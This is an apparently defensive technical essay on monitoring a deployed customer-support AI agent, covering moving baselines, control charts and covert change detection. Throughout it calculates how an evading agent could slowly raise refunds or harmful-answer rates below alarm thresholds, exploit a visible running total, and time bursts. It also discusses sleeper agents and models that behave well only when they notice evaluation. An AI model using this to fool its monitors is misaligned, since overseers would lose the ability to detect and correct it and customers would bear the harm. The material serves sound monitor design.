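CheckerBoard and OPAB both require deliberately wrong predictions. If the two classes are equally common, about half of the predictions are wrong, or about 50,000 in a CheckerBoard test of 100,000 cases. OPAB needs about 300 errors to detect a difference between 20% and 30%. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate errors aren't an option in some settings. The support team could instead vary something harmless, such as whether the agent invites customers to write again, but it would then learn only the effect of that invitation.

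Holdouts avoid deliberate errors but are vulnerable to spillover. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test at a large recommender in which some countries got an algorithm that promoted recent content. Engagement with that content was also higher in control countries whose tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries, apparently because both algorithms learned from the same data. In a holdout, spillover makes a self-caused shift look like an outside one. If staff copy the agent's answers into help pages that everyone reads, half of the agent's effect might reach the held-out customers. Their share of difficult requests would rise to 23%, and the company would blame outside causes for half of the increase.

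Brennan and colleagues compare three remedies in simulations:

- Assigning whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm reduces spillover only as far as users influence others in their own cluster.
- Training each algorithm only on its own group's data leaves both with less data, and the smaller group suffers more.
- Dividing the content between the groups as well as the users separates them further, but leaves each algorithm with less to recommend.

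Shared data can reverse a result. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for an algorithm that always picks the option that has done best so far. On its own it can get stuck on a bad option, but in a shared test it learns from the other algorithm's experiments without losing any reward to run them, and so looks better than the other algorithm. They suggest increasing the apparent winner's share of traffic in stages. If overall performance gets worse, the test probably ranked the two algorithms in the wrong order.

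Slow feedback is a particular problem for CheckerBoard. At 5,000 requests a day, a trial of 1,000 requests lasts less than five hours, so a customer who writes again the next day returns in a later trial, perhaps after the pattern has changed. Three-day trials would catch most of these customers, but 100 of them would take 300 days. Changes in people's habits take even longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT over four weeks. A later paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen that support. A test that swapped conditions every few hours would probably have missed this shift.

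A capable agent might also recognise the trial, which *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns can invalidate an evaluation's results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor. Yet it mentioned unprompted that it might be under evaluation in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so reading a model's output is a poor way to check whether it has noticed.

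If the support agent behaved well only during a three-week test, the company would wrongly conclude that the agent wasn't causing the shift. With a permanent holdout, the agent has no separate test period to detect, as long as nothing in a request reveals that a comparison is under way.

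## Decide whether the baseline may adapt

A holdout can show that the agent caused a shift, but the staff must still decide whether to accept the new behaviour as normal. For harmful answers, they can keep the limit at 1%, however much the agent learns. Many other measures, such as the average refund the agent grants per request, have no natural limit. Staff can't say what the right average is, but they would want to investigate a sudden change.

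Suppose the average refund starts at $3.00, and the monitor raises an alarm when an hour's average is more than 50 cents from the baseline. If the agent learns to recognise a product fault that deserves a full refund, the average might rise to $4.00 for a good reason. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would then go off every hour. A baseline that follows recent data would soon accept the new level, but an agent could also move that baseline without setting off the alarm by raising refunds very slowly.

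### The speed limit of a moving baseline

Suppose the baseline moves 1% of the way to each new hourly average, and refunds start to rise by 0.4 cents an hour. A fixed baseline would set off the alarm after about 125 hours. With the moving baseline, write v for the speed of the rise and a for the update rate. Each hour the baseline closes a share a of the gap, and the rise adds v:

next gap = (1 − a) × gap + v

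The gap stops growing when the two effects cancel, so that a × gap = v, or

gap = v / a

Here that is 0.004/0.01, or 40 cents. Without noise, the alarm never sounds. After 1,000 hours, or six weeks, the average refund has risen by $4.00. At 5,000 requests a day, this costs the company an extra $20,000 daily.

The alarm therefore limits only how fast refunds can rise undetected. That limit is the update rate times the alarm gap, or half a cent an hour. A rise of 0.6 cents an hour would set off the alarm after about 180 hours. With a faster update rate, the baseline adjusts to justified changes sooner, but the limit rises in proportion. After a justified jump of $1.00, the alarm stays on for 69 hours with a 1% baseline and 7 hours with a 10% baseline, but the 10% baseline would let refunds rise by up to 5 cents an hour without an alarm.

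Noise makes evasion slower. If hourly averages vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 cents, a gap of 40 cents sets off the alarm in about 16% of hours. An agent that slows to raising refunds by 0.1 cents an hour keeps the gap at 10 cents. It then needs 4,000 hours to raise refunds by $4.00, and has about a 12% chance of setting off the alarm in that time.

### Control charts for groups of agents

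Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this dilemma in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, using simulated groups of agents that learn from each other. In the main set-up, five agents each combine GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, with a database of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 have permanent answers and 10 have answers that change over time. Each agent starts with a different share of the answers and can learn the rest only by asking other agents. In every iteration, it picks a random partner and asks five questions, favouring those it has not asked recently.

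The agents have to keep learning to stay accurate. When they kept their first answers, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better.

To monitor the group, the researchers asked every agent the same questions at each iteration and converted the answers into vectors. They measured the distances between all agents at all times, then compressed these into one number per iteration, so that similar states of the group got similar numbers. A control chart raised an alarm when the number was more than k standard deviations from the mean of a reference window. The fixed chart used iterations 100 to 300 as its window, while the adaptive chart used the latest 200 iterations. As the group learned, the fixed chart soon raised repeated false alarms, which the adaptive chart mostly avoided.

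The researchers then added a sleeper agent, which behaved normally until iteration 400 and then began answering with a planted phrase, with a probability that rose to 75%. When the probability rose over 10 iterations, the adaptive chart detected the change clearly, and the other agents' accuracy dropped sharply but partly recovered. When it rose over 800 iterations, the control limits drifted with the group and the chart gave few signals, while the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

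The adaptive chart's second weakness is that a steady drift also widens its limits. If the values rise in a straight line, the newest value in a 200-value window is above the window's mean by about 100 times the drift between consecutive values, but the window's standard deviation is 58 times that drift. Without noise, the newest value is therefore only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, however fast the drift. With independent normal noise and limits at three standard deviations, a steady drift that has filled the window raises the alarm rate from 0.27% to at most about 0.7% of iterations.

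For larger tests, Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple rule for looking up answers. In one slow attack, 100 sleeper agents among 100,000 planted their phrase in the databases of 57% of the others, and the chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs without sleepers. In other slow attacks, with only 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every other agent, but the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 in groups of 1,000 or more.

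### What the theorems prove

The main theorem covers only adaptive charts. It shows that enough sleeper agents can shift the group's number by any amount below a certain ceiling, with probability as close to 1 as they like. They can also keep the chance of an alarm at every step as close as they like to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

The proof fixes the expected number of planted answers and spreads them evenly over more and more windows. The total shift stays the same size, but the shift within any one window shrinks towards zero. An adaptive chart compares values only within a window, so spreading the answers out slowly hides the shift from it. The number of sleepers makes the result reliable.

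The theorem assumes that the group's normal numbers are independent and follow one distribution. It also assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the number of planted answers, up to a limit that sets the ceiling, and that rarer planted answers disturb each step less. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations violate the independence assumption and that they have not derived the other assumptions from the agents' behaviour.

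"Undetected" here means that alarms are no more frequent than usual. With limits at three standard deviations, a false alarm occurs about every 370 steps, so staff would still get several alarms during a long attack. If they investigated each one thoroughly, they might discover the attack by luck.

A second theorem states the trade-off between learning and security. Its proof shows that adaptive charts miss slow sleepers, while fixed charts raise false alarms after a legitimate shift larger than their limits. According to the theorem, the probability of such a false alarm is close to 1. This is right if the shift lasts and the chart checks it many times, but a single check after a shift just past the limit would raise an alarm only about half the time.

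Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that under suitable conditions no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every adversary. They also explain why CUSUM doesn't solve this problem. If its baseline comes from a recent window, the shift becomes part of the baseline, whereas if the baseline is fixed, legitimate learning accumulates as evidence of a change.

The conjecture must hold when learning and sabotage produce identical data, because any monitor would then raise alarms equally often for both. It is less convincing when the monitor has other information. In the simulations, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers, so a monitor could require a fixed minimum accuracy on those 40 and still allow learning about the other 10. For a real agent, cases with human-checked labels can serve the same purpose.

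### Slow poisoning of network monitors

Security researchers found the problem long before language-model agents existed. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector of unusual traffic on an internet backbone in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). An attacker who plans to flood a target first adds harmless traffic on the same route, so that the detector learns to expect large swings. The detector normally missed 4% of floods. Adding 10% to the traffic for one week raised this to 24%, and adding 5% more each week for three weeks raised it to 50%. The researchers called the gradual version "Boiling Frog".

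*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) explains that the attack works because of how the owners retrain the detector. Each week they remove the anomalies it has found and train it on the rest, so anything it misses helps to define normal traffic for the next version. The proposed defence measures the spread of traffic with medians, which a few extreme values can't move far. But the paper tests gradual poisoning on simulated traffic with no long-term trend, because a detector can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. Medians would also give little protection against the support agent, which can shift all of its refunds at once.

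Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast an attacker can move a baseline. Their detector raises an alarm when an observation is further than a radius r from the average of past data. The attacker's best strategy is to place every observation exactly at that distance. After i such observations, the average has moved by

- i/n radii, if it moves 1/n of the way to each new observation
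- at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, if it includes all past data and started with n observations

In the refund example, r is 50 cents and n is 100. Moving the baseline by $4.00, or eight radii, takes 800 observations at a constant update rate, but at least 298,000 if the baseline includes all past data. However, a baseline that includes all past data also adapts very slowly to a justified change.

An attacker who supplies only a share ν of the data is much weaker, because ordinary data keep pulling the average back. The baseline then moves at most ν/(1 − ν) radii on average, however long the attack lasts. In tests with real web traffic and 20 known attacks, Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker would need to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic to succeed. They also propose restoring a safe earlier baseline and pausing updates whenever the false-alarm rate gets too high.

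Later results vary by field. For industrial control systems, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that a neural-network detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in a standard dataset. For malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that retraining for drift did little against attackers who disguise their programs. Those with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded 98.2% of the time, down from 99.9%. Training on disguised malware almost eliminated attackers' success but helped little with drift. When both methods were combined, attackers succeeded about 19% of the time.

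### What each remedy still misses

The staff can keep the 1% baseline for sudden changes and add a second safeguard against slow ones. For the rise of 0.4 cents an hour, without noise, the options compare as follows:

| Safeguard | When staff find out | Slow changes it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit $1.50 from the starting average | After about 375 hours | Any total change below $1.50 |
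| A cap of $1.00 on the baseline's total movement | After about 375 hours | Any total change below $1.50 |
| A second baseline that moves 0.1% an hour | After 134 hours, at a rise of 54 cents | Any change slower than 0.05 cents an hour, however far it goes |
| Staff approval for every baseline update | When a reviewer objects | A series of changes that each seem acceptable |

For a slow rise, a capped baseline works like a fixed limit. The baseline stops after moving $1.00, and the alarm sounds when refunds rise another 50 cents above it. Both methods also depend on a clean starting period. Helm and colleagues warn that an adversary active in the reference period can influence the standard for judging all later behaviour.

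If learning justifies a larger change, staff will have to reset the limit. An agent whose behaviour seems reasonable at two reviews could raise refunds by $4.50 before the third alarm. Reviewers should therefore see the total change since deployment as well as the change since the last reset.

Monitoring on several time scales works without a fixed limit, but it only lowers the rate at which an agent can raise refunds undetected. An agent that raises them by just under 0.05 cents an hour can still add $4.00 in about 11 months. The slower baseline also prolongs alarms after justified changes, from three days to 29 for a jump of $1.00.

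Approval can fail in the same gradual way, as Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show for updates to diagnostic software. They call the result "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug has to be only about as good as the last. In their simulations, an update passed if tests showed that it was better on sensitivity or specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people it classifies correctly) and at most five points worse on the other. In one simulation the proposed updates slowly got worse. In another they improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final specificity:

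| Staff compare each update with | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| Nothing, because they allow no updates | 0.787 | 0.697 |

Comparing each update only with the latest version let small losses add up. Comparing only with the first version became too lenient once the software had improved, because an update could be much worse than the current version and still pass. Comparing with every approved version worked in both cases, but it relies on stable conditions. When the ranking of versions kept changing, that policy ended with a specificity of 0.632, lower than the 0.772 from never updating.

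Reviewers also need time for problems to appear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when correct labels arrive late, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone notices. If customer disputes take a month to settle, the staff should approve a new refund baseline only if all its data is at least a month old.

The holdout offers another safeguard, because its human staff face the same product faults and policy changes as the agent. If half of the baseline's data came from them, the agent's average refund could rise at most $1.00 above theirs without setting off the alarm, however slowly it rose. Kloft and Laskov's formula gives this limit, which is one radius, for ν = 1/2. The safeguard fails if the human staff start to copy the agent's refunds, and it can't detect a change that leaves the average unchanged, such as larger refunds for persistent customers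 and smaller ones for everyone else.

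## Calculate what an evading system can do before the alarm

A capped baseline or a holdout stops an agent from moving the standard staff use to judge it, but the agent can still exceed that standard by a small amount for a long time. The earlier delay calculations assumed that the size of the shift did not depend on the false-alarm budget, γ, but an evading system that knows γ can pick a smaller shift when γ is larger.

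Ramtin and colleagues, whose paper supplied the exact CUSUM formulas for Brownian motion, calculate how much harm an evading system can do. In their model, the system chooses a shift μ that depends on γ and holds it constant from the change point onwards. The monitor runs a CUSUM designed for exactly that μ, which has the shortest worst-case delay of any detector with the same budget. Real monitors have to guess μ, so they do worse. Ramtin and colleagues measure harm as damage, the shift multiplied by the average delay.

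### How small the shift has to be

Each unit of time gives the monitor μ²/2 units of evidence on average, so γμ²/2 is the evidence that the shift would produce over a period as long as the budget. The delay depends on what happens to γμ² as γ grows:

| γμ² | Delay for large γ | Covert? |
|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | (2/μ²) log(γμ²) | No |
| Approaches a constant, θ | A fixed share of γ | Yes |
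| Approaches zero | γ | Yes |

A change is covert if its detection delay grows in proportion to γ. A shift of fixed size belongs in the first row, where the delay follows Lorden's law and grows only with log γ. In the second row, the delay as a share of γ is

(e^(−h) + h − 1) / (e^h − h − 1), where e^h − h − 1 = θ/2

For θ = 1, this is 56%. In the last row the monitor is useless, because the alarm comes no sooner after the change than it would have by chance.

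Over a time γ, noise moves the path by about √γ in either direction, and a shift of size μ moves it by μγ. The two are equal when μ = 1/√γ, which is therefore the critical size. At that size, the shift is barely detectable even with data from the whole period, so the system can continue for a time proportional to γ and do damage of order γ × 1/√γ = √γ.

A much smaller shift gains little extra time, since chance alone would set off an alarm after γ on average. With μ = γ^(−3/4), the damage is only about γ^(1/4). A much larger shift sets off the alarm too soon. With μ = γ^(−1/4), the damage is about γ^(1/4) log γ, which also grows more slowly than √γ.

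### The damage at a budget of 10,000

These limits apply to very large budgets, but the exact formulas work for any budget. For γ = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, the threshold h satisfies e^h − h − 1 = 50, so h is 4.01. The delay is 200 × (0.02 + 4.01 − 1), or 605, and the damage is about 61. The first-row formula gives a delay of 921.

The second and third columns below assume a CUSUM designed for the true shift. The last two use Hadjiliadis and Poor's formula for a CUSUM designed for a different shift.

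| Shift μ | Average delay | Damage | Damage if the CUSUM assumes a shift of 1 | Damage if the CUSUM assumes a shift of 0.033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 | 36 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 | 282 | 71 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 | 77 | 215 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 | 88 | 58 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The largest possible damage against the ideal monitor is 77, about five times the damage from a shift of 1. For any γ, the most damaging shift is about 3.3/√γ. It lasts 23% of γ on average and does 0.77√γ of damage.

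A larger budget therefore does much more harm against an evading system than against a fixed shift. Raising γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 adds only about 9 units of time to the delay for a shift of 1, but the largest damage from a small shift rises tenfold, from 77 to 768.

A smaller shift also makes the eventual alarm weaker evidence of a change. The data at the alarm are about 5,000 times more likely under the change than under the baseline for a shift of 1, but less than nine times more likely for a shift of 0.033. Staff who investigate the weaker alarm may find nothing obvious and attribute it to chance, and the damage would then continue.

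If the CUSUM is tuned to a shift of 1, an evading system can do damage of up to 289 by choosing a shift of about 0.08. A CUSUM tuned to 0.033 limits the damage to 77 for any constant shift, but it takes 66 units of time, rather than 15, to detect a shift of 1. A designer who worries about both evasion and slow detection can run two CUSUMs and set each to raise a false alarm about every 20,000 units of time, so that together they raise one about every 10,000. The pair limits the damage to about 110 and detects a shift of 1 in about 16 units of time.

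### What this means for the support agent

The number of harmful answers in the staff's daily sample of 100 has a standard deviation of about 1, so a shift of μ = 1 means about one extra harmful answer a day in the sample. With γ at 2,090 days, the most damaging shift is 0.072 extra harmful answers a day, which raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 1.07%.

Among all 5,000 daily answers, that is 3.6 extra harmful ones a day. The ideal monitor would take about 490 days to raise the alarm, and by then the agent would have given about 1,750 extra harmful answers. A jump to 3% would add 540 before the running total with a threshold of five detected it. At its normal rate, though, the agent would give more than 24,000 harmful answers over the same 490 days. The monitor can't prevent covert harm, but an agent that avoids the alarm for that long has to behave almost normally.

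The staff's actual running total is designed for a jump to 3.5%, so it gives an evading agent much more room:

| Harmful error rate | Average delay | Extra harmful answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.4 days | 540 |
| 2% | 20 days | 1,000 |
| 1.5% | 101 days | 2,500 |
| 1.25% | 370 days | 4,600 |

The damage is proportional to the noise. If the measurements have standard deviation σ, a shift of μ standard deviations is σμ in the original units, and the largest damage is 0.77σ√γ. To halve the damage, the staff would have to read four times as many answers, because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the sample size. If they read 400 answers a day, the 1,750 extra harmful answers would fall to about 875.

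Cutting the budget to a quarter, from 2,090 days to about 520, has the same effect. Against a fixed jump to 3%, that cut would speed up detection by only about a day. A team that takes evasion seriously should therefore accept more false alarms than under the earlier cost calculation, which was for a change of fixed size.

### Separate observations

Most monitors receive separate observations, so CUSUM's sum overshoots its threshold and the exact formulas for Brownian motion fail. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, this problem disappears as an evading system's changed distribution approaches the baseline. Each observation's score shrinks, and the average overshoot shrinks to zero.

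For example, if the support agent's monitor is designed for a jump from 1% to 3%, each harmful answer adds 1.10 to the sum, so the sum can overshoot the threshold by a lot. If the monitor is designed for a rise to 1.07%, each harmful answer adds only 0.07.

Two formulas that statisticians had long used as approximations then become exact in the limit:

average time to a false alarm = (e^h − h − 1)/D₀

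average delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1)/D

D is the KL divergence, as before, and D₀ is the average evidence against the change while the baseline still holds. They can differ when the shift is large (1.32 and 0.92 a day for the jump to 3%), but in the cases the paper works out they become equal as the shift shrinks. The same three regimes appear, with γD₀ in place of γμ²/2.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that the overshoot vanishes. It is enough that, for any level, a single score that exceeds the level does so by a small amount on average. Ramtin and colleagues prove this condition for normal and exponential distributions. A simpler argument works if an observation can take only finitely many values, as with the staff's labels of harmful and acceptable.

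For normally distributed data, the system can shift the mean, the variance or both. If it raises the mean by μ and the variance from 1 to 1 + s, the evidence per observation is about μ²/2 + s²/4. The change is covert if μ and s both shrink at least as fast as 1/√γ. With a budget of 10,000 observations, the most damaging rise in the variance alone is 4.7%. For the exponential distribution, which often describes waiting times such as the time between two complaints, the most damaging change in the average wait is about 3.3% with the same budget.

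The 2026 paper also defines damage more generally, as the delay multiplied by a power of the KL divergence, D₀^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The most damaging change is always at the boundary between detectable and covert, and its damage grows like γ^(1−ρ). For a small shift μ in the mean, D₀ is about μ²/2, so ρ = 1/2 makes damage proportional to μ times the delay and gives the √γ result again. If harm grows more slowly than the shift, the maximum damage grows faster with γ. With ρ = 1/4, harm grows with the square root of the shift, and multiplying γ by 100 multiplies the maximum damage by about 32 instead of 10.

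### Hiding a radio signal

This theory comes from research on covert communication, which studies how to send a message without revealing that anyone is transmitting. In the standard example, Alice transmits to Bob while Willie listens for anything beyond background noise. If Willie is to learn nothing and Bob is to read the message without errors, Alice can send at most about √n bits in n uses of the channel. This limit, called the square-root law, has the same explanation as the damage result. Alice has to reduce her power to about 1/√n, so each use gives Willie evidence of only about 1/n and lets her send about 1/√n bits.

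Early work assumed that Willie collects all his data and then decides once whether Alice was transmitting throughout. In *LPD Communication* (LPD means "low probability of detection"), Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that a real listener rarely knows when a transmission might start and wants to detect it quickly. They therefore gave Willie a change detector, and analysed CUSUM, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure and the Shewhart test. The Shewhart test judges each observation alone, like the staff's rule of five errors in a day.

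Unlike the evading system above, Alice in Huang and colleagues' model aims to finish before the alarm with high probability, and she chooses both her power and the length of her message to do so. An AI system might do the same if it had a limited task, such as copying a file out of a company's network in small pieces. The designer would then need to measure safety by the probability that the alarm comes before the last piece leaves, rather than by the average delay.

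### Attacks on physical control systems

Engineers who protect power grids and chemical plants have studied a more powerful opponent that can read and overwrite sensor data. The controller uses a model of the process to predict each sensor reading and compares the prediction with the reading that arrives. The detector squares the differences and combines them into a scaled value, z, whose average in normal operation equals the number of sensors. A chi-squared detector raises an alarm whenever z exceeds a threshold α. A CUSUM adds up z − b, where the constant b must exceed the number of sensors or the sum would rise during normal operation.

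*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes two ways to avoid detection. A zero-alarm attack keeps the detector at or below its threshold at every step. A hidden attack keeps the alarm rate exactly equal to the false alarm rate in normal operation. Both assume an attacker who knows the process, controller and detector completely, so they describe a worst case.

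In a zero-alarm attack against a chi-squared detector, the attacker can hold z at α forever. Against CUSUM, it can make one large push that raises the sum to the threshold, but must then keep z at b or below on average. If the process is stable without its controller, the effect of the first push fades, and the lasting error the attacker can cause is proportional to √z. If the process is unstable, the error can grow without limit and never trigger an alarm.

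Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, conclude that the limit on lasting error is √(α/b) times higher with the chi-squared detector than with CUSUM. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, add a compromise that sums z over a sliding window. For two sensors and false alarms in 1% of steps, the limits are:

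| Detector | Largest z the attacker can hold | Relative size of the lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, one step at a time | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Chi-squared, window of 10 steps | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| CUSUM, with b close to 2 | 2.0 | 1 |

If false alarms are acceptable in 10% of steps, the advantage of CUSUM over the one-step detector shrinks from 2.1 to 1.5. In Murguia and Ruths's simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, the advantage was only 1.28 because they set b at 6, twice its minimum.

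CUSUM's second advantage is that it keeps a private running sum, which a detector that tests each step separately doesn't have. The sum depends on all the data since the last restart, and the plant never sends it over the network. To stay exactly at the limit, the attacker has to know the sum just before the attack starts.

The support team has the same reason to keep its running total private. Suppose the agent could see the total and raised its error rate to 3% only on days that started with the total at zero. With a threshold of five, it would have an average of 23 days at the higher rate, spread over about 51 days, before the alarm. It would give about 2,300 extra harmful answers in that time, compared with 540 if it stayed at 3% regardless of the total.

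### Why silence can be evidence

Hashemi and colleagues point out that a zero-alarm attack also stops the false alarms that occur by chance in normal operation. The detector doesn't check for this, but an operator might notice. If false alarms normally occur in 5% of steps, the chance of 100 steps without one is only 0.6%.

A hidden attack removes this clue and also lets the attacker do more. The detector records only that z exceeded α, so the attacker can keep z at α for 95% of steps and make it very large for the other 5%. In simulations, Hashemi and colleagues set z to 10 or 100 times α in those steps, which pushed the process much further from normal. A detector with a single threshold puts no finite limit on such attacks. A second alarm for extreme values would restore a limit, as would a rule that staff check the size of every alarm as well as the number of alarms.

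The support team learns little from the main alarm not going off. With a budget of 2,090 days, a normal agent has about a one in three chance of going that long without a false alarm. It is more useful for the staff to watch for a lack of harmful answers in the samples, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding none in five days is only 0.7%. If they find none, the agent may have improved, or it may have learned which answers the staff will read. Customer complaints about answers outside the sample would help to distinguish the two. A second CUSUM, set to detect a fall in the error rate, can flag the lack of harmful answers automatically. It wouldn't detect an agent whose rate has risen to 1.07%, because that agent's samples look almost exactly like normal ones.

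### Which assumptions favour the monitor

The covert-adversary results assume that the system knows γ. This favours the system only slightly, because the damage curve is flat near its peak. With γ at 10,000, a system that guesses a value four times too large or too small still does damage of about 69, compared with a maximum of 77. Keeping γ secret is therefore a weak defence. Ramtin and colleagues mention earlier work on changing shifts that doesn't assume the system knows γ.

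The assumption of a constant shift favours the monitor. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang's *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes attackers who switch on and off so that CUSUM's sum falls back between bursts. To keep the average sum below a chosen level, the attacker must make each burst last no longer than that level divided by D, and each pause longer than that level divided by D₀. After two days at 3%, the support agent would need at least three days at 1%, and it could misbehave on at most 41% of days. But an attacker who can't see the sum controls only its average, and chance will eventually take the sum over the threshold.

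Kurt and colleagues recommend running three detectors together. CUSUM checks for lasting changes of the expected kind, and a test on each observation checks for bursts. The third detector compares the distribution of recent data with the baseline without assuming anything about the attack, so it can also detect small persistent shifts. Running all three causes more false alarms than running any one alone, so each needs a higher threshold. Mixed strategies for both sides, and secret signals that the monitor adds to the data, can restrict an evading system further.

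Assuming that harm is proportional to the shift can overstate or understate the risk. If harm grows with the square of the shift, a system gains nothing from hiding. With γ at 10,000, a shift of 1 does damage of 15, and a shift of 0.033 does only 2.5. This might apply if customers can easily correct small mistakes but not large ones. If a single harmful act does most of the damage, such as leaking a master password, the size of the shift and the average delay are poor measures of the risk. The staff would have to prevent that act directly, because any alarm based on accumulated evidence would come too late.

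The model also assumes that the monitor knows the baseline exactly, which strongly favours the monitor. To distinguish a normal rate of 1% from 1.07% with 97.5% confidence on each side, the staff would have to check about 74,000 answers before deployment, which would take two years at 100 a day. After the 10,000 checks considered earlier, the normal rate could still be 1.2%, so a monitor that allowed for this uncertainty would treat the covert agent's 1.07% as normal.

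## Use randomness the system cannot predict

In the damage calculations, the alarm rule was fixed and the agent chose its best response. But a company that expects evasion can change the rule, and the agent can then respond to the change, which makes this a game. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Sometimes the equilibrium requires one side to act at random.

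### A thief who may not exist

"Salami slicing" is fraud by many small thefts, such as rounding thousands of payments to the nearest penny and keeping the difference. Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, treat it as a game between the owner of an account and a thief who may not exist. The owner sees only her holdings:

holdings = random noise − total stolen so far

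The noise is Brownian motion whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. At any moment, the owner can pay a cost M to shut out any thief, and she pays it even if there is none. The thief sees the noise and chooses how fast to steal. Both sides discount later amounts at a rate r, which can be read as the chance per unit of time that the game ends for an unrelated reason. With r = 0.05, that happens after 20 units of time on average.

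A support agent that may be granting improper refunds roughly fits this model. The noise is the ordinary variation in refunds, and M is the cost of taking the agent offline.

The owner tracks P, the probability that a thief exists, given her holdings so far. If her holdings fall by slightly more than she expected, P rises by about

λ × P × (1 − P) × unexpected fall

where λ is the rate at which she expects a thief to steal when her belief is P. The faster the theft she expects, the more a fall in her holdings tells her.

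Every extra bit of theft raises P, which brings the shutdown closer and reduces the thief's future income. In equilibrium, this loss equals the gain from the extra theft. For example, with r = 0.05, M = 3 and P at 50%, λ is 0.41. Stealing an extra 0.1 raises P by 0.41 × 0.25 × 0.1, or about one percentage point, which reduces future theft by 0.1. If the owner expected slower theft, extra theft would affect her belief less, so the thief would steal more than she expected, and if she expected faster theft, he would steal less than she expected.

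The formulas give one theft rate for each belief:

| Owner's belief that a thief exists | Theft per unit of time | Thief's expected future theft, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| 68% | 0.25 | 0, because the owner shuts him out |

The thief slows down as suspicion grows, but he still gradually reveals himself. At a belief of 50%, his theft raises P by about two points per unit of time on average, while a complete pause would lower it by the same amount.

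### When the owner should stop

The owner should pay for the shutdown when her belief reaches

b = Mπ√r / (√π + 2M√r)

With r = 0.05 and M = 3, the numerator is 2.11 and the denominator is 3.11, so she stops when her belief reaches about 0.68. If her belief starts at 0.1, her expected total cost is about 0.82, with 0.61 for theft and 0.21 for a possible shutdown. Stopping immediately would cost her 3.

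The formula holds only for M up to √π/(2√r), which is about 3.96 when r is 0.05. With M = 5, it would give a threshold of 0.88, where a thief steals at a rate of 0.25. Waiting there would cost the owner an expected 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22 per unit of time. But it would also give her a 5% chance per unit of time that the game ends and she never has to pay the 5. That chance is worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 per unit of time, so she would rather wait. A thief who knew this would steal faster, which would make her want to stop.

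Ekström and colleagues find an equilibrium for these higher costs by letting the owner stop at random. For M = 5, their formulas imply that she never stops below a belief of about 0.85 and always stops at 0.87. Between these two beliefs, her chance of stopping starts at 0.14 per unit of time and rises without limit. The thief steals at a rate of about 0.29 in this range, so waiting costs the owner exactly as much as it saves, and she is willing to leave the decision to chance. Her chance of stopping is just high enough to keep the thief at that rate.

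For the support agent, the cost of the response matters a lot. The earlier refund example implies that total daily refunds vary by about $100 for ordinary reasons. Suppose a shutdown costs $5,000 and the company expects to replace the agent in about a year. Then M is 50, while the limit for a fixed threshold is 17. The company would begin to randomize the shutdown only when its belief reached 97%, because by then a thieving agent would be taking only about $14 a day. If the company could instead suspend the agent's power to grant refunds for $500, it should do so at a belief of 36%.

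### Limits of the salami slicer model

Ekström and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the thief is either active throughout or absent, and that the owner has unlimited holdings and can only stop or wait. The model also rules out taking a large sum at once, since a sudden jump would reveal the thief. It therefore doesn't cover a single catastrophic act.

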